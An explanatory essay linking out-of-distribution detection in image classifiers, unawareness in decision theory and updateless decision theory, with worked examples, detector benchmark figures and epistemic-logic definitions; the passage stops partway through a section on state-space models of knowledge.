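# Out-of-distribution flags as awareness of unawareness, and what they license an updateless agent to do

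## What are novelty flags, unawareness and updateless policies?

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that develops methods for recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. Unawareness, a topic in economics, logic and philosophy, is failing to conceive of a possibility, as opposed to conceiving of it and doubting whether it holds. In decision theory, an updateless agent chooses a complete plan using its initial beliefs and keeps to it, even when a later observation makes some step of the plan look like a plain loss. Researchers have mostly studied these subjects separately. All three apply when a machine that has already fixed its plan encounters something unfamiliar, and a detector flags it without identifying it.

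### An airplane among cats and dogs

Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user then gives it a photograph of an airplane. This example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The training photographs came from a source with its own regularities, such as which animals, cameras and backgrounds it includes, and a distribution is a statistical description of that source. Another cat photograph from the same source is in-distribution, while the airplane photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different source.

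An input can be OOD in more than one way. If the training set held only photographs, a cartoon of a cat is OOD too, but "cat" is still the right answer; Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift. The airplane is a semantic shift because it belongs to a class the model never saw, so the right answer is not among the labels. Odd-looking inputs need not be OOD. A dog of a rare breed in bad light may be very unusual and still come from the training distribution.

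The classifier assigns probabilities only to "cat" and "dog", and these sum to one, so it cannot answer "neither". If the airplane happens to have features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence.

So engineers add a detector. It computes a score for each input, usually from the classifier's internal features or its output probabilities, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. The flag is a single bit, with no label or description of what is strange about the picture. Engineers choose the threshold, and a stricter one will catch more airplanes but also flag more ordinary dogs.

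### What is on the list and what is not

Decision theory describes a choice with a table. The columns are states, the ways the world might be that the agent does not control. The rows are acts, and each cell holds the outcome of an act in a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a walk with or without an umbrella, where the states are "rain" and "no rain". A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act *f* weights the utility of its outcome in each state *s* by the probability of that state:

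U(*f*) = Σ u(*f*(*s*)) · P(*s*)

In an example with invented numbers, a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a walk with it is worth 6 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0. The walker's prior, meaning her probabilities before she looks outside, includes a 0.3 probability of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7, against 6 for taking it, so she leaves it.

Now she looks out and sees dark clouds, which she expects on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She updates by conditioning, which means keeping only the cases that fit the observation and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The probability of rain becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The expected value of going without the umbrella drops to about 3.7, so she takes the umbrella.

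All of this is uncertainty. The walker does not know whether it will rain, but her table has a column for rain. Conditioning only moves probability between the columns she already has, so if the table has no column for volcanic ash, seeing clouds cannot make her assign ashfall any probability. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe the standard theory as binary, in that all the states on the agent's list are possible and no others are. The listed states are the "known unknowns". The theory leaves open how an agent should draw up the list.

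An agent is unaware of a possibility when that possibility is missing from its list because the agent has failed to conceive of it. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes uncertainty as a lack of information and unawareness as a lack of conception. More data about rain resolves the walker's uncertainty about rain but doesn't make her think of ash.

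*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's short book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, gives a better example, because something like it happened. A conservationist considers releasing a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus she wants to get rid of. Her table has one column for the moth eating the cactus and one for it not doing so, but none for the moth itself becoming a pest and eating native plants. (In Australia in the 1920s, the real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other imported pest controls there turned out badly.) She is uncertain whether the moth will eat the cactus but unaware of the danger to native plants.

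An agent can also be between having the missing column and having no idea that one is missing. The conservationist might suspect, perhaps from the record of other imported species, that releasing the moth could matter in some way she has left out. This is awareness of unawareness. She is aware that her list is incomplete but cannot name anything to add to it. She may not be able to *know* this in the strict sense, since *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) derives from two axioms about knowledge that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything.

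Writers differ on how much counts as unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that test, a physicist in 1850 was unaware of electrons, and a tenant who momentarily forgets that landlords sell flats is unaware of that possibility. This is a broad notion of unawareness, but it depends on what can enter a decision, not on inner experience, so one can at least try to apply it to a machine.

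### When the list grows

Awareness growth occurs when the agent thinks of the missing possibility. The conservationist sees a moth settle on a native plant, realises that it might become a pest, and has to redraw her table. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two pure forms of awareness growth. In a refinement, the agent splits an old possibility into finer ones, as when "the moth eats the cactus" becomes "eats the cactus and becomes a pest" and "eats the cactus and does not". In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility incompatible with everything already on the list. Their example is a tenant who had considered only whether the rent would rise, and then realises that the owner might sell the flat, leaving nothing to rent.

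Conditioning does not cover these changes. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule tells an agent what to do when she learns that a proposition she had already entertained is true. The tenant had no probability for a sale, conditional or otherwise, so has nothing to rescale.

One remedy is to include a catch-all column from the start, with a label such as "none of the above", for everything the agent has not described. The tenant's table would have a third column headed with question marks. When she thought of a sale, she would split "sold" off from that column and leave the rest unchanged, so the expansion would become a refinement of the catch-all.

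The cells in the catch-all column are hard to fill in. Dominitz and Manski quote the economist Mark Machina, who recommended a final catch-all state for an agent with reason to expect the unexpected but conceded that it would have "a very ill-defined consequence". This is a serious problem for calculating expected utility, because the catch-all adds a term, the probability that something undescribed happens times the utility of the act if it does, and the agent has little idea of either factor. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the column even makes sense to the agent, because "everything else" seems to presuppose a complete set of possibilities from which she can subtract the ones she knows. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) disagrees and argues that orthodox Bayesian reasoning with catch-alls handles growing awareness well.

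### Choosing a policy before the coin lands

The walker with the umbrella can decide what to do after she sees the sky, or she can decide beforehand what she will do under each sky. A policy is a plan of the second kind, with an act for every situation the agent might observe. With two skies and two acts she has four possible policies, and the best is "umbrella if cloudy, none if clear". In her case it makes no difference when she decides, because the policy that looks best beforehand includes, for each sky, the act that will look best once she has seen it.

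That agreement can fail when somebody else responds to a prediction of what the agent would do. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest being who predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for the $100.

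| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After seeing tails, an agent that updates assigns heads a probability of zero. It then faces a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, without conditioning on what it has since observed. Under that prior, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so it pays.

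Many people find paying absurd. The $10,000 is gone, Nesov stipulates that no second game will follow, and paying gains the agent nothing in the world it actually lives in. Defenders of paying reply that Omega does not pay on heads if the agent would refuse on tails, and before the toss nobody would choose to be an agent who refuses. Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the agent should decide using its beliefs from before the toss or after it.

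The theory behind the paying agent goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted a few months after Nesov's puzzle. Dai describes an algorithm that has preferences about how a set of possible worlds, represented as programs, turns out. Given an input, it works out what would happen across all of those worlds if it responded to that input with each possible output, and picks the output with the best expected result. It never updates by setting the probabilities of worlds that conflict with its observations to zero and rescaling the others.

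Such an agent still responds to evidence, following a policy chosen using its prior. In another of Dai's examples, the algorithm has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and its score depends on the accuracy of its probabilities. The best policy according to the prior is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls left. After one red draw, that probability drops from 1/2 to 4/9, just as it would with conditioning. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a later post on the limits of the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes updateless learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted.

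The contents of the prior are therefore important. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950 · (1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 · *p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below about 0.33. Another commenter objected that No-mega is far less likely than an Omega who is standing there asking for money. That is a reasonable argument for a small *p*, but an agent can assign a value to *p* only if it has thought of No-mega. An agent that never has will pick the paying policy as though *p* were zero.

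### What a flag might change

Suppose this agent has committed to paying and then thinks of No-mega. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study cases like this in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They stress that the agent needs a new prior over a longer list of possibilities, which it can't get by conditioning. An open-minded agent sets a new prior and follows the policy it should have chosen at the outset, while a closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its original policy. In both cases, the agent can describe what it has discovered.

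A flag gives it much less. After flagging the airplane, the classifier still has only two labels, and neither is "airplane". Does the flag make the system aware that it is unaware of something, as the conservationist is when she suspects a danger she cannot name? And may an agent committed to a policy change it because of a flag, before it can say what caused the flag? Li and colleagues write about classifiers and Macé and colleagues about commitments. Neither work connects the two subjects, so any connection between them is an inference.

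The answer matters most for agents that commit early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins. Macé and colleagues worry that the same incentive could push advanced AI systems to commit to a policy as soon as possible, before their rivals do. The earlier a system commits, the fewer possibilities it will have considered. In their example, it has never conceived of a bargaining partner with a certain attitude to fairness. A system with a detector might get a flag when it first meets such a partner, well before it has worked out what is unusual about them, but it will already have made its commitment.

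## What does a detector's flag report, and what does it miss?

What a flag indicates depends on what the detector's score measures. Most scores measure how unsure the classifier is about its label, how far the input's features are from those of the training data, or how thinly the training data cover that kind of input. Some detectors instead give the classifier an extra label for "unknown".

### Where the threshold goes

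By the usual convention, a high score means a familiar-looking input. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, write the rule with a score *s* and a threshold τ:

flag *x* if *s*(*x*) < τ

Engineers often have no representative novel inputs with which to set τ, so they run the detector on familiar inputs that they kept out of training, and commonly choose τ so that 95% of these pass. With 1,000 such photographs of cats and dogs, they would set τ to the 51st lowest score, leaving 50 photographs below it. Any detector with τ set this way flags about one familiar input in twenty, but a better detector flags more of the novel inputs.

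Researchers usually report that quality as the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR@95. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a novel input that passes without a flag, and "miss rate" is a plainer name for the measure. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would have a miss rate of 95%. A second measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

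### An unsure classifier

The simplest score is the classifier's top probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The network's last layer produces a number *z* for each of its *K* labels, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ

If the numbers for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 0, the top probability is about 0.95. If they are 0.4 and 0, it is about 0.60, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the input. Later variants apply the same idea to the largest *z* itself or to the entropy of the probabilities.

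Such a flag is evidence that the classifier is unsure which of its labels to apply. Li and colleagues argue that this answers the wrong question, because the engineers wanted to know whether the input came from a different source. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar input or sure about a novel one.

Uncertainty scores often flag inputs from the training distribution and miss inputs from outside it. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show objects from more than one class, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is reasonable even though they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, uncertainty scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and gave it pictures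 of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could have separated those dogs from the trucks.

They also ran the top-probability detector on 14 larger ImageNet models and three sets of novel images. Its average miss rate was 66.5%, which is poor. The mismatch that Li and colleagues describe limits these detectors, but a flag is still some evidence that an image is novel, because the detector flags about a third of novel images and only a twentieth of familiar ones.

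The results on text were worse. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs drawn from image captions, four uncertainty scores missed 95% or 96% of the novel inputs, no better than random flagging. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, they missed 83% to 88%. But the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training pairs, so the shift is a covariate shift, and a model that stays confident on them may well be correct.

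### Distant features

Before its last layer, a network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its features, written φ(*x*). A detector can ignore the labels' probabilities and measure how far these features are from those of the training data. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which a 2018 method applied to neural networks. Engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class *c*, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within classes, and in which directions:

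*d*(*x*, *c*) = (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c)

*s*(*x*) = −min_c *d*(*x*, *c*)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the class average. If dogs average 10 on the feature with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 is three standard deviations away, so its distance is 9. With many features, Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction according to how much familiar inputs vary along it, so a gap counts for less where they vary more. The minus sign means that familiar inputs still get high scores.

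A flag from this detector is evidence that the input's features are far from those of every training class. The detector would flag the airplane if the network had learned features that distinguish airplanes from cats and dogs. But training rewarded the network only for telling cats from dogs, so it may not have learned those features.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar inputs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training had not required the network to represent the differences between dogs and cats.

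For ImageNet models, Li and colleagues split the errors into two parts. They estimated the first by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel ones. The classifier still made errors on the harder novel sets, and they treat these as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier is only a proxy for the best possible one. The second part arises when irrelevant features outweigh those that could separate the novel inputs. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required the novel images, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising novel textures and wildlife. An engineer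 would therefore need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing which features to use.

### Low density

A detector can instead estimate how the training inputs are distributed, without using the classifier. A density model assigns each input a density *p*(*x*), and the detector flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is below a threshold λ, again set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The flag then supports the claim that density is low at *x*, which seems closer to what the engineers wanted to know.

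But low density can pick out the wrong inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model captures how frequent each breed is, a typical dog looks 100 times more out-of-distribution than a typical cat, because the dogs are spread over more breeds. This difference doesn't help detect images that are neither dogs nor cats, such as airplanes.

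There is a deeper problem, which would remain even if the density model were perfect. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data are encoded. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard rule for what happens to a density when an invertible function *f* re-encodes the data. For a single number it is:

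*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

Suppose the brightness of photographs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness looks unusual. If the file stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 at a brightness of 0.1 and about 0.56 at 0.9, so a detector that flags the lowest-density 5% will flag the brightest photographs. If the file stores the square root, the density is about 0.63 at 0.1 and 1.90 at 0.9, and the detector will flag the darkest ones. The photographs are the same in all three cases, and no information is lost.

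Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any distribution whose density is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible re-encoding that makes every point's density equal its score. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even an engineer who insists on a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, cannot tell from it which individual points are unusual.

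Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose an encoding to defeat a detector, and their results do not imply that ordinary image formats mislead detectors this badly. Still, cameras, compression and resizing all affect the encoding, and nobody designs them to give unfamiliar things a low density. In one picture that Le Lan and Dinh constructed, a few white pixels stand out against many near-black ones, but a perfect density model flags a particular shade of dark grey. The white pixels are rare, but their values fall within a tiny range, which keeps their density high.

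One remedy is to divide by a second density that describes where novelties are likely to occur. Re-encoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Li and colleagues reach the same ratio from Bayes' rule. The probability that *x* is out-of-distribution depends on *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*), and a density model supplies only the denominator. The numerator requires a guess about how novelties are distributed, and it is hard to guess this for things one has not conceived of.

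Without the numerator, a better model of familiar data may be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2. The accurate model is centred on 0, so it gives a familiar value of −2 the same density as a novel value of 2. A model centred very far to the left describes the familiar data badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right, which is the best ranking for this task. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet features, where detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

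### An extra label for "unknown"

The fourth approach changes the classifier. An open-set classifier, in the form considered here, has *K* + 1 labels, the last of which is "unknown", and a flag is simply a case where that label wins:

flag *x* if *p*ₖ₊₁ is the largest of *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ₊₁

A network learns an "unknown" label from examples that engineers have to collect, whereas the catch-all column in a decision table needs none. A flag is evidence that the input resembles those examples more than it resembles any familiar class.

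Li and colleagues trained such a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The "unknown" label had come to mean something like "cups, skyscrapers and similar objects".

The same difficulty affects detectors that engineers tune or train on known novelties. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the apparent gain remains when the kind of novelty is new. They fitted detectors on some images from a novel dataset and tested them on others from the same dataset, as is usual, then repeated the test with that whole dataset left out of the fitting. For a linear detector on the features of classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs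 in 100 classes, the AUROC dropped from 94.5% to 74.7%. A score that used no novel data reached 80.8%, so fitting had made the detector worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of novelty. On ImageNet the drop was smaller, from 98.9% to 91.7%, and the fitted detector stayed slightly ahead of the unfitted score. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such loss.

All four kinds of flag rely on scores that compare an input with the training data, or with a few stand-ins for novelty. An input can look strange by any of these scores and still belong to a class on the model's list of labels, such as "cat". So none of the flags means that the right label is missing from the list.

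### Attempted repairs

Researchers have known about many of these failures for years and have proposed several remedies. Li and colleagues tested the popular ones.

Adding the Mahalanobis score to the top probability, after putting both on a common scale, helped some models detect novel textures but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. When the network gives a novel object the same features as a familiar one, both scores fail, because both are computed from those features.

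Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it sees an example from a set of outliers. In one test, this improved detection for most sets of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes, because the network had learned to give uncertain predictions for odd-looking pictures in general, including those it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

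A more principled approach is to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which parameters the model should have. One can train several networks and see where they disagree, on the theory that they will agree near the training data and diverge away from it. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the parameters would be settled and the networks would stop disagreeing, even about an airplane, which would still be out of distribution. They tested this with an approximate Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

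Larger models trained on more data do better. On ImageNet-OOD, the top-probability detector missed 83% of novel images with a small network and 56% with the largest one tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues estimate that even this model has an irreducible error of more than 5% because of indistinguishable features. They also found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, did much better. Those models had already been trained on the "novel" classes, which were missing only from their final list of 1,000 labels.

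### What a detector could learn in principle

All of this leaves open whether someone might yet find a method that works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treat that as a mathematical question. In their setting, a learning algorithm *A* receives a sample *S* of *n* labelled examples, all of them familiar, and returns a classifier *h* with *K* + 1 labels. In use, the classifier meets a mixture *D* of familiar and novel inputs, and its risk *R*_D(*h*) is its average loss on that mixture. Detection is learnable, for a given family *H* of classifiers and a given set of possible mixtures, if some algorithm satisfies

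E[*R*_D(*A*(*S*))] − inf_{*h* ∈ *H*} *R*_D(*h*) ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows,

for every mixture *D* in the set. In words, a single algorithm that sees only familiar examples has to approach the best result possible with that family, whatever the novelties turn out to be.

If the set contains every possible mixture, this is impossible for any family that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and novel. The reason is that familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose some blurry photographs could equally well show a dog, which is familiar, or a wolf, which is not. The classifier will make fewer errors by passing them if wolves turn out to be rare, and by flagging them if wolves are common. The training set contains only dogs, so it holds no information about how common wolves will be. The algorithm therefore returns the same classifier in both cases, and that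 classifier cannot be the best one for both.

Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a condition for learning. Let α be the weight on errors with novel inputs and 1 − α the weight on errors with familiar ones. For any fixed classifier, the weighted risk is linear in α. Learning requires the lowest achievable risk to be linear in α too, a condition that can fail when familiar and novel inputs overlap.

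Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. A family's VC dimension measures how many different ways its classifiers can divide up a set of points, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. But a family with finite VC dimension cannot learn detection, even without overlap, if any input could in principle be flagged and there is no limit on how many inputs its classifiers may accept as familiar. Roughly, this is because almost any boundary between familiar and novel might be the true one, and such a family cannot draw them all.

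They also prove positive results, each of which narrows the problem:

- For neural networks and for the top-probability score, without overlap, a large enough network makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size do satisfy this, although a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² values, so it is little comfort in practice.
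- If there are only finitely many familiar distributions to consider, and inputs stay within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one classifier must come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on the familiar inputs and, at the same time, on every novel distribution that might accompany them.
- If a minimum gap separates familiar from novel inputs, detection is learnable with a suitable family of classifiers. A simple method that compares an input with its nearest training examples then works in the limit, given some conditions on the inputs and on the familiar classes.

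The gap condition is Fang and colleagues' formal version of a far novelty. For near novelties, which may overlap with familiar inputs, they suggest that detection may not be learnable, and they leave a fuller theory as an open problem. These are worst-case theorems, so a detector may still do very well on the novelties it encounters. But the guarantees all depend on an assumption about what the novelties can be like. Fang and colleagues do not discuss unawareness, but it follows fairly directly that someone who has not conceived of a novelty would have difficulty checking that it satisfies the assumption.

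### Near and far novelties in 2026

Benchmarks distinguish near from far novelties more loosely. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near novelties as unseen classes similar in meaning to the familiar ones, and far novelties as data whose content differs substantially. When the familiar classes come from CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, the classes of CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. The split on ImageNet is less principled. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it is based on how hard the novelties are to detect, so near novelties are harder to detect there partly by definition.

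The table gives miss rates when each detector is set to pass 95% of familiar inputs. The two CIFAR rows come from *AOE* (2026) and show the old top-probability baseline. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares that baseline with a new score on one ImageNet model. The fifth row comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector matches images against written descriptions. The last row comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image model, and reported the best one for each dataset. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain near novelties, and iNaturalist contains images of plants.

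| Familiar data and detector | Near novelties missed | Far novelties missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top probability | 48% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, top probability | 55% | 59% |
| ImageNet, top probability | SSB-Hard 81%, NINCO 61% | iNaturalist 37%, Textures 61% |
| ImageNet, Vendi score | SSB-Hard 70%, NINCO 42% | iNaturalist 15%, Textures 43% |
| ImageNet, image–text detector | NINCO 61% | Textures 18% |
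| ImageNet, best of 21 on EVA02-L | SSB-Hard 33%, NINCO 17% | iNaturalist 1%, Textures 21% |

Detectors have improved, and detecting some far novelties is now close to solved. The image–text detector missed only 0.01% of handwritten digits when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. The last row somewhat overstates performance, though, because nobody can pick the best detector for a novelty before seeing it.

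Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from errors in ImageNet. Other researchers had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and found 2,597 that they could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators kept 655 of these that clearly showed something outside the list, covering 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original labellers had filed under "electric ray". These are especially difficult near novelties, because every picture had once passed a human check as a member of a familiar class. With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors missed 65% of them. The best supervised model of the eight tested missed 64.4%.

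A further experiment on image–text models bears directly on unawareness. These models measure how well a picture matches a written label. A detector can add a list of labels for things outside the familiar classes and flag a picture when too much of its total similarity goes to the added labels. Without such a list, the best model missed 71.8% of the novel images. With about 20,000 labels that a language model had generated as close relatives of the familiar classes, it missed 51.3%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave it the actual names of the 522 novel classes, it missed only 6.0%. The model's representation of the images was already good enough, but the detector lacked the right words and needed someone who already had the missing concepts to supply them.

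Detectors perform less predictably outside everyday photographs. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. Their own method had the best average AUROC, 93.9%, against 70.8% for top probability. One detector that needs novel data for its calibration reached 98.4% on the medical tasks but 54.4% on ImageNet. On videos from inside the body, top probability scored about 40%, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the novel images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Some detectors also did worse on the most extreme novelties than on milder ones.

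### What a flag is worth when novelties are rare

A detector's miss rate is the probability that it fails to flag a novel input. Someone who has just received a flag needs to know how likely the flagged input is to be novel, and that depends on how common novel inputs are.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are novel, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. The 80% is realistic for a good detector, since Rozumnyi and colleagues report a miss rate of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. (EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, so it had met many of those "novel" classes before.) The 5% follows from the usual threshold. The 1% is only an assumption, and it is far from obvious where an agent would get such a rate. Out of 10,000 inputs:

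| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

P(novel | flag) = 80 / 575 ≈ 13.9%

P(novel | no flag) = 20 / 9,425 ≈ 0.2%

So about six flags in seven are false alarms, because the probability of novelty was only 1% before the flag. The flag is still substantial evidence. It is 16 times as likely for a novel input as for a familiar one, so it raises that probability to about 14%.

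Catching more novel inputs would hardly help at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all of them, its flags would be right 100 / 595, or about 17%, of the time. The limit comes from the 495 false alarms. Engineers could reduce these by moving the threshold, but the detector would then miss more novel inputs. The rate of novelty matters much more. If 10% of inputs were novel, the same detector's flags would be right 64% of the time.

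An unflagged input has only a 0.2% chance of being novel, but that is mostly because novel inputs are rare to begin with. The detector still misses one novel input in five, which would be 2,000 in a million inputs. An engineer who stopped the system at every flag would stop it 57,500 times over those million inputs and still miss the 2,000.

The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 80% of novelties, whatever their kind. Even on EVA02-L alone, the best detector for each dataset caught between 35% of the novelties (for the mislabelled ImageNet pictures) and 99% (for plants). At 35%, the probability of novelty is 6.6% after a flag and 0.7% without one. Choosing the right detection rate requires knowing what sort of novelties to expect.

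### Flags without unawareness, unawareness without flags

Whether a flag could count as awareness of anything is a separate question, but it can clearly come apart from unawareness in both directions.

A flag without unawareness is the more common error in the worked example. Most of the 495 false alarms would be unusual-looking inputs that the system has the right labels for, such as a dog of a rare breed in bad light, or a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Even a correctly flagged input may have a label on the list, as the cartoon cat does. If some of the 100 novel inputs are like this, the probability that a flagged input belongs to a missing class is lower than 14%.

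Unawareness without a flag is rarer here but more worrying, because nothing prompts anyone to look. The network that knew only airplanes, cats and trucks had no concept of a dog, and it mapped dogs onto the features of cats. The people who first labelled the picture of a Denison barb took the fish for an electric ray. Even the best detector Rozumnyi and colleagues tried accepted about half of such pictures unless they supplied the names of the novel classes.

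Some missing possibilities may never appear as strange inputs. The conservationist in the earlier example had not thought that the moth might become a pest. A camera on her test plot would record only familiar images of moths on cactus until the first moth settled on a native plant.

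## How can an agent know that it is unaware of something?

A man is having a house built and has decided where the driveway will go. City regulations prohibit a driveway there, but he has never considered that they might. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes this example from the economist Oliver Hart, who failed to foresee the problem with his own home. Asking whether the man could know that he is missing something requires a definition of unawareness, which is surprisingly hard to give.

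The man does not know that the regulations forbid his driveway. A neighbour who has wondered about the regulations but hasn't looked them up doesn't know it either, but the neighbour knows that he doesn't know. In 1994 the economists Modica and Rustichini turned this difference into a definition. An agent is aware of a proposition *p* if he knows *p*, or knows that he does not know *p*:

A*p* = K*p* ∨ K¬K*p*

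A stands for "is aware of", K for "knows that", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The neighbour satisfies the right-hand half of the definition. The man satisfies neither half, so he is unaware of the regulation.

Beyond these two levels, the man also doesn't know that he doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on upwards. In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, the computer scientists Halpern and Rêgo write that the intuition behind the definition is that an unaware agent lacks knowledge at every level. Under suitable assumptions, lacking knowledge at the first two levels implies lacking it at all the others.

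A question can be enough to end unawareness in this sense. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists usually model knowledge with states like the columns of the umbrella table. Let Ω be the set of all states, and let an event be any set of states, so that "rain" is the set of states in which it rains. In each state *s* the agent considers some set of states possible, written P(*s*). He knows an event E if all of those states belong to E:

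K(E) = {*s* : P(*s*) ⊆ E}

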